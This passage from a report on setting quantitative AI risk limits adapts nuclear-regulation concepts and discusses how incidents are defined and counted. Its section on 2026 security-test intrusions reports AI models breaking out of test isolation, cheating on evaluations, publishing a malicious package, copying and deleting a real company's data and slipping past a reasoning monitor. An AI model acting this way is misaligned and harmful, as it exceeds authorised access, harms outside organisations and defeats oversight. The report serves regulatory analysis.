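A developer could even reverse the original problem by relying blindly on mitigation instead of prevention. It could allow one incident per year and claim that only 1 in 10,000 becomes a catastrophe. If the true share is 1 in 100, F is again 100 times the target.

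Paired limits let a developer make a weaker claim about each factor. With both limits at 1 in 100, the developer doesn't have to convince the regulator that either number is as low as 1 in 10,000. Weaker claims are also easier to support with evidence. About 300 system-years without an incident would support the claim about λ, and about 300 realistic tests without an escalation would support the claim about q, each with roughly 95 percent confidence. Showing a λ of 1 in 10,000 with no mitigation would take about 30,000 system-years. But the smaller samples are enough only if the tests resemble real incidents and whatever causes an incident doesn't also weaken the response.

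A Canadian working group limited this trust in another way in its 1978 proposal for licensing the country's CANDU reactors. Griesmeyer and Okrent explain that designers could not assume serious failures were rarer than a set rate, however reliable the ordinary equipment seemed. They also could not assume less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that the special safety systems, such as emergency cooling, would be unavailable. The group wanted to compensate for uncertainty and to make designers consider both prevention and mitigation.

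For the grid system, this would be a limit on F with a cap on the credit for prevention. Suppose the regulator refuses to use any λ below 1 in 100, whatever the developer claims. It then calculates an F of 1 in 100 for the system with no mitigation and rejects it. To pass, the developer needs a q of at most 1 in 100. A limit on q would give the same result, but this rule is more flexible. The regulator could accept a lower λ, such as 1 in 1,000, once the developer had enough evidence for it, and the highest q that passes would rise to 1 in 10.

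### How a limit on the share can punish prevention

A limit on q can also discourage prevention, as the Commission warned NRC staff in 1990. Suppose users of one kind of AI agent report 10,000 incidents in a year, of which 10 become catastrophes, so q is 0.1 percent. Developers then add a safeguard that prevents 9,000 harmless incidents. The next year there are 1,000 incidents and still 10 catastrophes, so q is 1 percent. If the limit on q is 0.5 percent, the safeguard has made the developers exceed it, even though the number of catastrophes has not increased.

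The problem remains even if the safeguard prevents some catastrophes. Suppose it leaves 1,000 incidents, of which 5 become catastrophes. The safeguard has halved F, but q has risen from 0.1 to 0.5 percent. q rises whenever a safeguard prevents a larger fraction of the harmless incidents than of the catastrophic ones.

The problem could be worse for AI than for reactors. A simple filter will probably stop clumsy attempts at misuse before it stops skilled ones, and routine software checks will catch familiar errors before strange ones. If the skilled attempts and strange errors are the ones most likely to become catastrophes, ordinary progress in prevention will raise q. A developer could also lower q by letting more harmless incidents happen, or by counting more of them.

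The regulator could keep the old denominator and divide this year's 10 catastrophes by last year's 10,000 incidents, so q would stay at 0.1 percent. This works for a year or two, but after the developers have replaced their models several times, nobody will know how many incidents the old safeguards would have allowed.

Another solution is to test mitigation on a fixed set of simulated incidents. The regulator might require operators to contain 99 out of 100 of them, including some severe ones. Preventing real incidents wouldn't change the result. Similarly, the NRC's requirement that a containment stay leak-tight for about 24 hours doesn't depend on how many accidents the designer has prevented. But a fixed test measures q only for the incidents it includes, and developers may learn to handle those particular ones.

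With a cap on credit, preventing incidents hurts a developer's result only if the number of incidents falls below the minimum the regulator will assume. Suppose that minimum is 5,000 a year, and a safeguard cuts incidents from 10,000 to 1,000 but leaves the number of catastrophes at 10. The share of incidents that become catastrophes rises from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. The regulator therefore calculates 10,000 × 0.1 percent, or 10 catastrophes, before the safeguard and 5,000 × 1 percent, or 50, afterward.

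### Limits on two frequencies

A regulator could instead limit both λ and F, as reactor regulators now do with core damage and large early releases. When the safeguard prevents 9,000 harmless incidents, λ falls by 90 percent and F stays the same, so the developers do better on the first limit and no worse on the second. Neither limit depends on the ratio between λ and F.

The limit on λ also has a purpose of its own. People may lose money, privacy or confidence in AI because of incidents that never become catastrophes, just as core damage worried the Commission even without a release. A regulator with this purpose can choose a λ that the public would tolerate instead of deriving it from F.

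But two frequency limits don't stop the overconfident grid developer, just as they don't rule out a reactor with a weak containment. If the limits are 1 in 100 for λ and 1 in 10,000 for F, the developer can claim to meet both without any mitigation. Only a developer whose claimed λ is close to 1 in 100 would need to bring q down to about 1 in 100.

New reactor designs have faced all three kinds of limit at once. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Regulatory Framework for New Reactors* (2012) lists the usual goals for core damage and containment failure alongside one of 1 in 1,000,000 per year for a large release. A design that barely met the first two goals would exceed the large-release goal by a factor of ten.

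The containment goal adds a requirement only for designs that are claimed to suffer core damage less than once in 100,000 years. If core damage happens at that rate or more often, the release goal already requires a containment that fails at most one time in ten. If the designer claims a lower rate, the release goal alone would allow a weaker containment, and at once in 1,000,000 years it would not require any containment. The containment goal therefore affects only the designs with the most ambitious claims about prevention, which are the claims the ACRS trusted least.

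NRC staff still recommended dropping the containment figure once new plants load fuel, partly because it had no common definition. They also thought that keeping it and large release frequency alongside large early release frequency would cause confusion and might seem an unnecessary burden to operators. The main drawback was that large early release frequency does not count containments that fail late, so plants would no longer track those failures in the same way. The staff planned to partly offset this by adding the older containment objectives to their guidance.

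An AI regulator would have to define F with similar care. If F covered only catastrophes that happened within a day of an incident, for example, it would exclude a catastrophe that criminals caused with a model stolen months earlier.

### Limits that depend on severity

All the limits so far treat a catastrophe as something that either happens or doesn't. If the threshold is $1 billion, an incident that costs $900 million doesn't count toward F, and one that costs $100 billion counts once. A regulator can avoid this by setting a different maximum frequency for each level of severity. The NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure for Future Plant Licensing* (2007) states that frequent events must have very low consequences and that rarer events may have higher ones. The maximum is a downward-sloping line or curve on a graph of frequency against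 severity.

F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed such a line for reactors in 1967, measuring severity by the amount of radioactive iodine released. According to Griesmeyer and Okrent, his line had a slope of −1.5 on a graph where each step along either axis meant a factor of ten. An accident that released ten times as much iodine therefore had to be about 32 times rarer (10^1.5 ≈ 32), so the line allowed larger accidents a smaller share of the total expected release than smaller ones. Later British papers used a slope of −1, which requires an accident ten times as large to be ten times as rare.

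For AI, a line could start from the same target as before, 1 in 10,000 per year for an incident that costs $1 billion. The maximum frequencies for smaller incidents would then be:

| Cost of the incident | Slope of −1 | Slope of −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| $100 million | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 300 |
| $10 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

A line does not penalise the safeguard that prevents 9,000 harmless incidents, because the safeguard makes low-severity incidents rarer and leaves the frequency of severe ones unchanged. A line may also suit AI because it doesn't require anyone to define a single event that corresponds to core damage. Such an event is hard to define for some advanced reactors too. In certain molten-salt designs, for example, the fuel is already liquid, so a limit on core melt would make little sense.

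But an overconfident developer can satisfy a line as easily as a limit on F. The grid developer still has no mitigation, but its claim that $1 billion incidents happen once in 10,000 years puts it exactly on the line. The NRC's feasibility study kept defence in depth as a separate part of its approach to allow for uncertainty.

Another problem is that Farmer applied his line to each accident separately, which doesn't limit their combined risk. If an AI developer did the same, it could list ten kinds of cyberattack, each with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing $1 billion in damage. Each kind would pass, but the yearly chance of at least one such attack would be about 1 in 1,000. The developer could even pass by describing one broad risk as ten narrow ones.

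Farmer expected only a few accidents at any reactor to come near the line, and he also proposed a limit of 0.01 premature deaths per reactor-year. Beattie (1975) calculated the highest risk to any member of the public from a reactor that conformed to the line, and suggested that it would be comparatively negligible. The Canadian proposal controlled totals more strictly by dividing accidents into bands by radiation dose and requiring the designer to add up the frequencies of all the accidents in each band. Splitting one accident into ten would not help the designer, because all ten would fall into the same band.

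Developers of some advanced reactors now use a method that combines a target line with limits on the total. The Nuclear Energy Institute published it in 2019 as *NEI 18-04*, and the NRC has endorsed it as one acceptable method. The designer groups similar accidents into families and plots each family's frequency against the radiation dose a person at the edge of the site would receive over 30 days. One point on the target line is 5 in 10 million per year for a dose of 750 rem, well above the 200 to 400 rem that the Canadian group considered lethal.

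The designer then adds up the risk from all the accidents and checks the total against the NRC's health objectives. The average risk of fatal cancer within ten miles of the site may not exceed 2 in 1,000,000 per year. NRC staff caution that the target line is not a regulatory limit. Designers use it to see which equipment matters most and whether they have enough layers of protection.

It would be harder to draw a line for AI, because deaths, financial losses and loss of control over a model have no common unit like radiation dose. A regulator could draw several lines, as General Atomics, a reactor company, proposed in 1980 and 1981 for radiation dose, cancer deaths and property damage. Koessler and colleagues note that risk thresholds seem to consist of several pairs of likelihood and severity much more often than a single pair. But loss of control may not have a natural scale, in which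 case the regulator would have to invent one.

The table compares these options, assuming the regulator accepts the developer's best estimates. The second column covers the safeguard that prevented 9,000 harmless incidents, and the third covers the grid developer that claimed a λ of 1 in 10,000 and had no mitigation.

| Form of limit | Does preventing harmless incidents hurt the result? | Must the grid developer add mitigation? | Main weakness |
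|---|---|---|---|
| F only | No | No | Allows complete reliance on one unproven estimate |
| λ and q | Yes | Yes | Rejects some systems that meet the target for F |
| λ and F | No | No | Requires no mitigation if the claimed λ is low enough |
| Line of frequency against severity | No | No | Needs a severity scale and a limit on the total |
| F with a cap on credit for prevention | Only below the minimum λ | Yes | Somebody must choose the minimum λ |

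The choice of a minimum λ would depend mostly on how well people can count incidents. With a target of 1 in 10,000 for F, a minimum of 1 in 100 means mitigation must stop 99 percent of incidents from becoming catastrophes, while a minimum of 1 in 1,000 means it must stop only 90 percent. A regulator with poor incident records would have little basis for choosing the lower minimum.

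## Which AI events would be counted, and how well are they counted now?

Reactor engineers can use physical barriers to mark the stages of an accident, although American regulators still never managed to define a "large" release. AI has no such barriers, so a regulator would have to choose when an incident begins and when it becomes a catastrophe. These choices can change the incident frequency (λ) and the escalation share (q) by a factor of a thousand without changing how safe AI is.

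The threshold for a catastrophe is easier to set than the threshold for the start of an incident, because developers and legislators already use figures such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Core damage in nuclear reactors offers some guidance on where an AI incident should be said to begin. A good threshold would be an event that, like core damage, always comes before the most serious outcomes and that investigators can establish afterward did or did not happen.

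### Cyberattacks

Suppose, as an invented example, that criminals use AI models to attack companies, and that one attack per decade costs more than $1 billion. The catastrophe frequency (F) is therefore 0.1 a year. A regulator could start counting at any of four points:

| Where counting starts | λ (per year) | q |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gets past a model's safeguards | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
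| Someone uses the model to attack a real system | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The attacker gains access | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The attack first does damage | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

The number of incidents and q multiply to the same F in every row. Suppose, though, that the regulator allows at most 1,000 incidents a year and a q of at most 1 in 10,000. The industry then meets both limits only if counting starts when the attacker gains access. If counting starts earlier, there are too many incidents, and if it starts later, too large a share of them become catastrophes. The regulator therefore has to define when an incident begins before setting the limits.

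The point at which an incident is defined to begin also determines which safeguards count as prevention. A login system that blocks an attacker counts as prevention if an incident begins when the attacker gains access, but as mitigation if it begins with the attempt.

Developers can often see in their own logs that someone got past a safeguard, so that is a convenient point to start counting. But the count would miss some catastrophes, because criminals can download a model and run it without the developer's safeguards, and developers switch safeguards off for some tests. If half of all catastrophes began in these ways, multiplying λ by q would miss half of F. Attempted attacks are a poor choice because most of them are probably automated probes that fail, so λ would mainly measure the amount of probing. Starting at the first damage leaves out intruders who have stolen passwords but not yet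 used them, and once damage has begun there may be little time left to respond.

Access seems the best of the four. It is serious in itself, investigators can often confirm it, and defenders can still limit the damage. The definition would have to be extended to cover attacks that overload a service from outside without gaining access.

The regulator also needs a rule for when to count related events as one incident. Suppose an AI agent releases a self-spreading program that costs 10,000 companies $200,000 each. This is a $2 billion catastrophe if it counts as one incident, but if each company's loss counts separately, none comes close to the threshold for a catastrophe and q falls. Grouping events by the attack that caused them seems right, though investigators may take months to discover that two intrusions had the same origin.

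### Biological misuse

The stages of a biological attack are further apart, and different people see each of them. In another invented example, models give useful advice about dangerous pathogens to people who mean harm 500 times a year. Five of these people each year try to obtain or make a pathogen. Someone releases one every 20 years, and one release in five kills more than 50 people. F is then 1 in 100 per year, and q is 1 in 50,000 counted from the advice, 1 in 500 counted from the attempt, and 1 in 5 counted from the release.

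A regulator who started at the release would wait about 20 years for the first incident. Starting at the advice would produce data immediately, but someone would have to judge what each user intended, because a vaccine researcher may ask similar questions. Developers do make such judgements. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. If Anthropic stopped a user after the model had helped but before the user tried to obtain a pathogen, the case would be a contained incident in a count that starts at the advice, but wouldn't appear in one that starts at the attempt.

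It is probably better to count an incident as beginning when someone tries to obtain or make a pathogen. An attacker can hardly avoid this step, and it is a physical act that police can investigate. But police may never hear about people who tried and gave up, which would make estimates of λ too low and estimates of q too high. Developers could still report separately how often their models give dangerous advice.

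### Loss of control

People don't agree on what loss of control means, so it is the hardest of these risks to count. Some definitions include failures that already happen every day, while others include only a future system that nobody could ever bring back under control. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) draws 12 scenarios from 130 earlier works and compares them on two measures. One is severity, meaning how many people the event affects and how badly. The other is persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive and dangerous behaviour, found that the scenarios fell into three groups:

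- A **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but falls short of the economic damage that the US government uses to mark a national-level event.
- **Bounded** loss of control causes great damage or suffering and is difficult, though not impossible, to contain.
- **Strict** loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

A regulator could treat a Deviation as the incident and Bounded loss of control as the catastrophe. If there were 1,000 Deviations a year and one of them became Bounded every ten years, λ would be 1,000 and q would be 1 in 10,000. If the regulator instead treated Bounded loss of control as the incident and extinction as the catastrophe, λ would be 0.1 a year and q would be the share of Bounded events that end in extinction. Nobody could measure that share from experience, because nobody would survive the first extinction to record it. Paired limits therefore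 make more sense with the first pair of definitions.

Persistence is a useful measure of severity to add to deaths and financial losses. A model that has copied itself to computers nobody can find may have done no damage yet, but it is much more worrying than one that deleted some files and then stopped. The second event would rank higher if only deaths and financial losses counted. Apollo Research describes its categories as approximate, without sharp numerical boundaries, so a regulator would still have to specify how persistent an event must be to count as a catastrophe.

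Apollo Research also describes a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough ability, resources and access that a single malfunction could set off Bounded or Strict loss of control. A regulator would learn little from counting how often this state begins, even though it gives the earliest warning, because it may last for years. The regulator could instead limit how long a system stays in it or forbid it altogether.

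A workable rule for λ might be to count an incident as beginning when an AI system takes an action that affects the outside world and that neither its operator nor the owner of the affected system has authorised. Many of these incidents will be trivial, such as a coding agent deleting the wrong folder, so the regulator might also need to set a minimum level of harm or persistence.

### Per interaction, per model, per developer or per year

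A frequency also needs a denominator. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) uses a weather forecast to illustrate this. A 40 percent chance of rain could mean that it rains at some point on 40 percent of such days, or that the chance of rain is 40 percent at any given minute, which would make some rain during the day almost certain. The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but it doesn't specify which event the probability refers to. The chance that one conversation with an AI system causes harm is usually low, but the chance that at least one conversation causes harm during a year is much higher because it adds up across users and days.

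Suppose five developers each offer four models, people use each model 500 million times a year, and 1 use in 10 million starts an incident. The same hazard then gives four different figures:

| Denominator | Incident frequency |
|---|---|
| Per interaction | 1 in 10 million |
| Per model | 50 a year |
| Per developer | 200 a year |
| For society | 1,000 a year |

A developer asked for its incident frequency would prefer the first figure. Gasiola and colleagues call such a choice "risk hacking" and recommend that regulators require estimates under several interpretations.

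The choice of denominator also determines what can increase the number of incidents a limit permits. A limit per interaction permits twice as many incidents if people use AI twice as much. A limit per model permits more when a developer splits one model into two, and a limit per developer permits more when a new company enters the market. Only a limit for society as a whole caps the total, but no single developer controls that total. A regulator could set a limit for society and divide it by expected use. In the example, a limit of 1,000 incidents a year across 10 billion uses allows 1 incident per 10 million uses. If use doubled, the regulator would tighten the allowance to 1 in 20 million.

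"Use" would also need a definition, because answering a question takes a few seconds, while an AI agent can work on one task for a day or more. Hours of work or number of actions might be a fairer measure for agents, though some hours are far riskier than others.

The choice of denominator doesn't affect q, as long as λ and F use the same one. In the table, if 1 incident in 10,000 became a catastrophe, q would be 1 in 10,000 in every row. A limit on q is therefore easier to compare across companies of different sizes than a limit on frequency. But q depends heavily on where the starting line is set and on how investigators group events, as the cyberattack example showed.

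Gasiola and colleagues raise a further problem with events that nobody has yet observed. One school of statistics would estimate their probability as zero, so a company that collected less data would find it easier to report zero risk. Regulators can avoid this by using a cautious upper estimate, which is roughly 3/n after n independent uses with no incident, by the same arithmetic as for the grid system's clean record. A company that found no incidents in 1,000 uses would have to report up to 3 per 1,000, while a company that found none in a million could report up to 3 per million. Checking more uses would then lower the reported figure, provided the company would have noticed any incident that occurred.

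### The security-test intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, as it explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It looked at 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. In August it found a fourth, from January, in records the first search had missed.

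All four began with a test in which a model had to break into a simulated target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but the test environment, built by the outside company Irregular, was connected by mistake.

Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. The repository's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour. In another incident, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic re-ran this model from points in the record of the incident for its alignment assessment in September. The model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

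Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one of the same name. It copied user data and deleted records, and it didn't stop when it recognised that the company was real. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Other companies had similar cases. Meta said in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error as well. Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May during a test run by Irregular, according to a report quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). The UK AI Security Institute reported a case that began differently. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately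 given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions online.

Whether these events count as incidents depends on whose consent the definition requires. The companies the models broke into had not authorised any access, so the events would count under a definition that requires consent from both the system's owner and the operator. If only the operator's consent matters, one could argue that the models stayed within their authorised limits, because the Claude test instructions didn't say which systems were off limits.

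The count also depends on which event marks the start of an incident. If an incident begins when a model or user gets past a safeguard, the OpenAI case counts, because the models broke out of isolation. The four Claude cases arguably don't, because Anthropic had switched off the usual cyber safeguards for the tests and the internet connection was already open. If an incident begins with an attempt, the research model alone could account for thousands, since it scanned about 9,000 targets. If it begins with access, all of the Claude, Meta, Google and OpenAI cases count. If it begins with the first damage, Opus 4.7's deletion of records would also count.

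None of the published accounts describes anything near 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. On Apollo Research's scale, these events look like Deviations.

The rates that can be calculated from Anthropic's figures vary widely. Its first search found six runs with intrusions, or about 1 in 23,500 of the runs it examined. Anthropic grouped four of those runs into one incident because they involved the same company, leaving three incidents, or 1 in 47,000 runs. After finding a fourth incident, it searched a much wider set of roughly 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. The seven runs with intrusions in that set amount to about 1 in 69 million. When Anthropic recreated the main features of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time.

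The 80 percent comes from a situation that Anthropic built to bring out the behaviour, while the 1 in 69 million is an average over a great deal of work in which the model had little opportunity to attack anyone. Neither is the rate for ordinary customers, who use models with safeguards in place. The most useful figure for setting a limit on λ would come from a random sample of real use, with separate rates for agents that can reach outside systems.

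Anthropic contacted two of the three organisations it had identified by July, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A count that relied on victims' reports might therefore have recorded no incidents.

It is also unclear how many lesser events there were. Anthropic's wider search found no others of similar or worse severity, but there may have been many minor ones. Later in September, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Scoop*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Marcus (2026) wrote in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* that most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Adding 20,000 minor incidents to the denominator would make q look tiny, even if the serious incidents were just as dangerous. METR (2026) also reported a clean result in August, when a first scan of its own evaluations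 found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### What the public databases count

The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports, had reached at least incident number 1,697 by 21 September 2026 (*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*). It added 101 incidents from August to October 2025, 108 from November to January, 109 from February to April and 148 from May to July 2026.

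The database's editor, Atherton (2026), warns in *AI Incident Roundup* against reading this as a rise of nearly half in a year, because incidents can enter the database long after they happen. The batch for May to July includes a cluster from Kosovo because Atherton noticed some reports about an election there and then looked for older ones. Such clusters partly reflect what the editors chose to research.

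The entries also differ greatly in severity. In one, scammers used a fake image of a missing puppy to ask a Florida couple for money. In another, an AI-enabled targeting system was reportedly implicated in a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school. In a third, Google's earthquake alert system reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people before the 2023 earthquake in Turkey.

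Whether that batch contains any catastrophes depends on how many deaths AI helped to cause. The school strike would count only if it killed more than 50 people and the targeting system contributed to it. The earthquake killed tens of thousands, but the alert system's failure would count only if better warnings would have saved more than 50 of them. Depending on how those two cases are judged, q for the batch is 0, 1 in 148 or 1 in 74. Any of these figures would be a poor guide to q for AI incidents in general, because news reports cover deadly events much more thoroughly than minor ones.

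The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has a much larger collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which contained about 18,935 entries in November 2026. Software compiles the entries from news articles. It uses a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

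The total includes both incidents and "hazards", which are events or circumstances that could plausibly lead to harm. The entries added on one day in November included a forecast of job losses in Germany over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. They also included a serious intrusion, in which an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website in June. An analyst would have to remove many entries before using the total as λ.

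The software also counts some events twice. The Meta intrusion, for example, has at least two entries. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) describes an incident without damage and lists the harm as reputational. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) describes changes to the other company's systems and lists the harm as economic or property-related. If a regulator counted an incident only once damage had occurred, only the second entry would qualify.

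More specialised collections avoid some of this noise. AI Hacking Incidents, a website that tracks cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI, lists 289 since 2023, including 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. It grades the evidence for each and marks the use of AI as confirmed in 146. Only 57 have two or more independent publishers, so one company's decision not to publish can keep an attack out of the record. The site says it counts published reports, not attacks.

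The Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs with British government funding, collects reports of AI systems lying, ignoring instructions or escaping their users' control. It recorded more than 300 in July, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The Chinese news site Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives exact figures of 306 and 158, and a total of 1,664 for the year so far. The category is broad, since a chatbot that lies to a user may pose no danger to anyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their intrusions in July, and the publicity may have prompted people to report behaviour they would previously have ignored.

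### Reports that the law requires

Mandatory reports could fill some of the gaps, because developers can see events that never reach the news. In California, the reports that SB 53 requires go to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential channel, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. California therefore does not yet have an annual total to compare with a limit.

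Outsiders may not be able to check the total when it arrives. The statute, which CounselStack reproduces, exempts individual incident reports from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that the state can share them with legislators and the governor but may redact them first. A researcher who can't see the individual cases can't tell whether two companies started counting incidents at the same point or counted the same event twice. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed report could help someone repeat an attack, but the state could reduce this problem by publishing the number of incidents at each stage and level of severity without naming the companies.

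CalMatters also notes that the law covers only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers and people who modify downloaded models could cause incidents that no one has to report. The law may also leave out test intrusions like those of 2026, since its definition mostly covers incidents that kill or injure people or in which a model dangerously deceives its developer. A regulator would need to count minor incidents as well to estimate q, because they make up most of the denominator.

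New York's RAISE Act also requires incident reports, and the EU's AI Act requires them from developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The three laws use different terms and definitions. One event could appear in all three sets of reports or in only one, so adding the sets would not give an accurate count of events.

The intrusions have led to calls for broader duties. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter in August arguing that the United States needs federal testing standards and disclosure obligations for evaluations of advanced models before a more serious incident happens. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a new AI safety regulator after the breach of the health department website. The regulator will require companies to report incidents quickly, according to the OECD's monitor.

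Reporting duties don't help with incidents that the developer hasn't noticed. Anthropic's earliest known intrusion took place in January, and the company found it in August. An honest report for the first half of 2026 would not have mentioned it. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about the incidents they do find, and a limit on λ could strengthen those reasons.

### Why the count can rise when the risk doesn't

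The number of incidents on record depends on at least three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share that someone detects and records

At the pace of the first ten and a half months, the count in AI Hacking Incidents would reach about 200 reported attacks for 2026, 2.5 times as many as in 2025. Criminals may be using AI 2.5 times as much. But the increase would be the same if they were using it only 1.5 times as much, with no change in the number of attacks per use, and the share of attacks that someone detects and publishes had risen from a fifth to a third (1.5 × 5/3 = 2.5). The record alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

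The kinds of attack on record offer a little more evidence. According to the site's reports, AI carried out attack work itself in none of the 27 attacks in 2024, 13 of 80 in 2025 and 79 of 177 in 2026. If investigators were only finding more attacks of every kind, that share should have stayed about the same. Attackers are probably giving AI more of the work, although security companies may also be more eager to write about attacks that involve it.

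The OECD tries to adjust for growth by dividing AI incidents by all AI news, and by that measure incidents have declined. But the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much AI is used. If incidents doubled while AI news tripled, the share would fall by a third even though twice as many people might have been harmed. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also uses such shares to track how media attention moves between subjects such as child safety and cyberattacks, a purpose they suit better.

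A regulator could estimate the trend more accurately by having independent auditors examine a random sample of AI use each year with the same method. If they checked 10 million agent tasks each year and found 20 intrusions one year and 40 the next, the rate per task would probably have risen, regardless of changes in total use or publicity. Whenever the auditors improved their tools, they would have to re-examine some earlier tasks to avoid mistaking better detection for more incidents.

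Auditors could estimate how many incidents they had missed by comparing two separate searches. If one search finds 30 incidents, another finds 40, and 20 appear in both, the usual estimate of the true total is 30 × 40 / 20 = 60. The two searches found 50 different incidents between them, so about 10 would still be missing. This works only if the searches are independent, meaning that the second is as likely to find an incident the first missed as one the first found.

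That may not hold for AI systems that search the records of other AI systems. Anthropic tested a new kind of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted that conclusion. Two such monitors could agree closely and still miss the same intrusion. At least one of the searches should therefore use different evidence, such as records of which outside computers the model contacted.

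## How can the share of incidents that become catastrophic be estimated?

The rarer catastrophes are, the harder it is to measure the escalation share (q). If nobody has seen one, the record fits a share of 1 in 100,000 about as well as a share of 1 in 10 million. With 10,000 incidents a year, the first share would produce a catastrophe every ten years on average, and the second would produce one every thousand years.

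An analyst can try to estimate q for AI using evidence from smaller losses, invented scenarios, expert judgement or near misses, but none of these methods is well tested for this purpose. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that historical data are sparse or absent for severe, improbable risks, and that researchers have hardly explored how far expert judgement can replace them.

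### Counting incidents that did not escalate

The simplest method is to count incidents and see how many became catastrophes. If none of n independent incidents did, the 95 percent upper bound on q is about 3/n, by the same rule used for the grid system's clean record. A limit of 1 percent therefore requires about 300 incidents without a catastrophe, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000.

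Even a developer that meets the limit may be unable to prove it. If q is exactly 1 in 10,000, the developer has only a 5 percent chance of getting through 30,000 incidents without a catastrophe. To have an even chance, it needs a q of about 1 in 43,000, less than a quarter of the limit. One catastrophe among the 30,000 raises the upper bound to about 1 in 6,300, and the developer then needs roughly 47,000 incidents in total, with no second catastrophe, to support the original claim.

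The incidents must also be independent. If 300 intrusions all exploit the same flaw, they mostly show what happens when that flaw is exploited, and the next intrusion may use a different one. The bound also depends on the mix of incidents. Suppose 270 of the 300 were trivial, such as a coding agent deleting the wrong folder, and 30 were serious. The bound for serious incidents alone is 3/30, or 10 percent. If serious incidents later make up most of the total, the old bound of 1 percent will be far too low.

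The biggest problem for AI is that the models keep changing. At 1,000 incidents a year, it takes 30 years to collect 30,000. A developer that replaces its model every six months and restarts the count never gets past 500 incidents, so it can't get the bound below 0.6 percent. It could carry the old record over, but only by assuming that the new model's incidents are no more likely to escalate, and a more capable model may do more damage before anyone stops it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that existing incident reports don't necessarily show how new models will behave.

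Some signs suggest that q is changing. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses from a single incident appear to be rising. If most of the incidents that disappeared were minor, both trends would push q up. Counting might therefore support a limit on q of 1 in 100, but probably not one of 1 in 10,000.

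### Extrapolating from smaller losses

A simple count ignores how large each loss was. An analyst who uses the sizes can learn more from the same record.

In many fields, large losses roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size makes a loss rarer by the same factor. Let x₀ be the smallest loss that counts as an incident and x_c the loss that counts as a catastrophe. Then:

q = (x₀/x_c)^α

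The tail exponent, α (the Greek letter alpha), determines how quickly large losses become rare. If α is 1, a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare. For incidents that start at $1 million and catastrophes that start at $1 billion, a modest change in α makes a huge difference:

| α | q | Catastrophes expected in 10,000 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8% | about 80 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.003% | about 0.3 |

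The usual estimate of α is the number of incidents divided by the sum of ln(x/x₀) over all of them, where x is the loss from each. Its standard error is about α/√n. If 100 incidents give an α of 1, the 95 percent range for α is about 0.8 to 1.2, so q lies between about 0.03 and 0.4 percent. With a simple count of the same 100 incidents, we could conclude only that q was below 3 percent.

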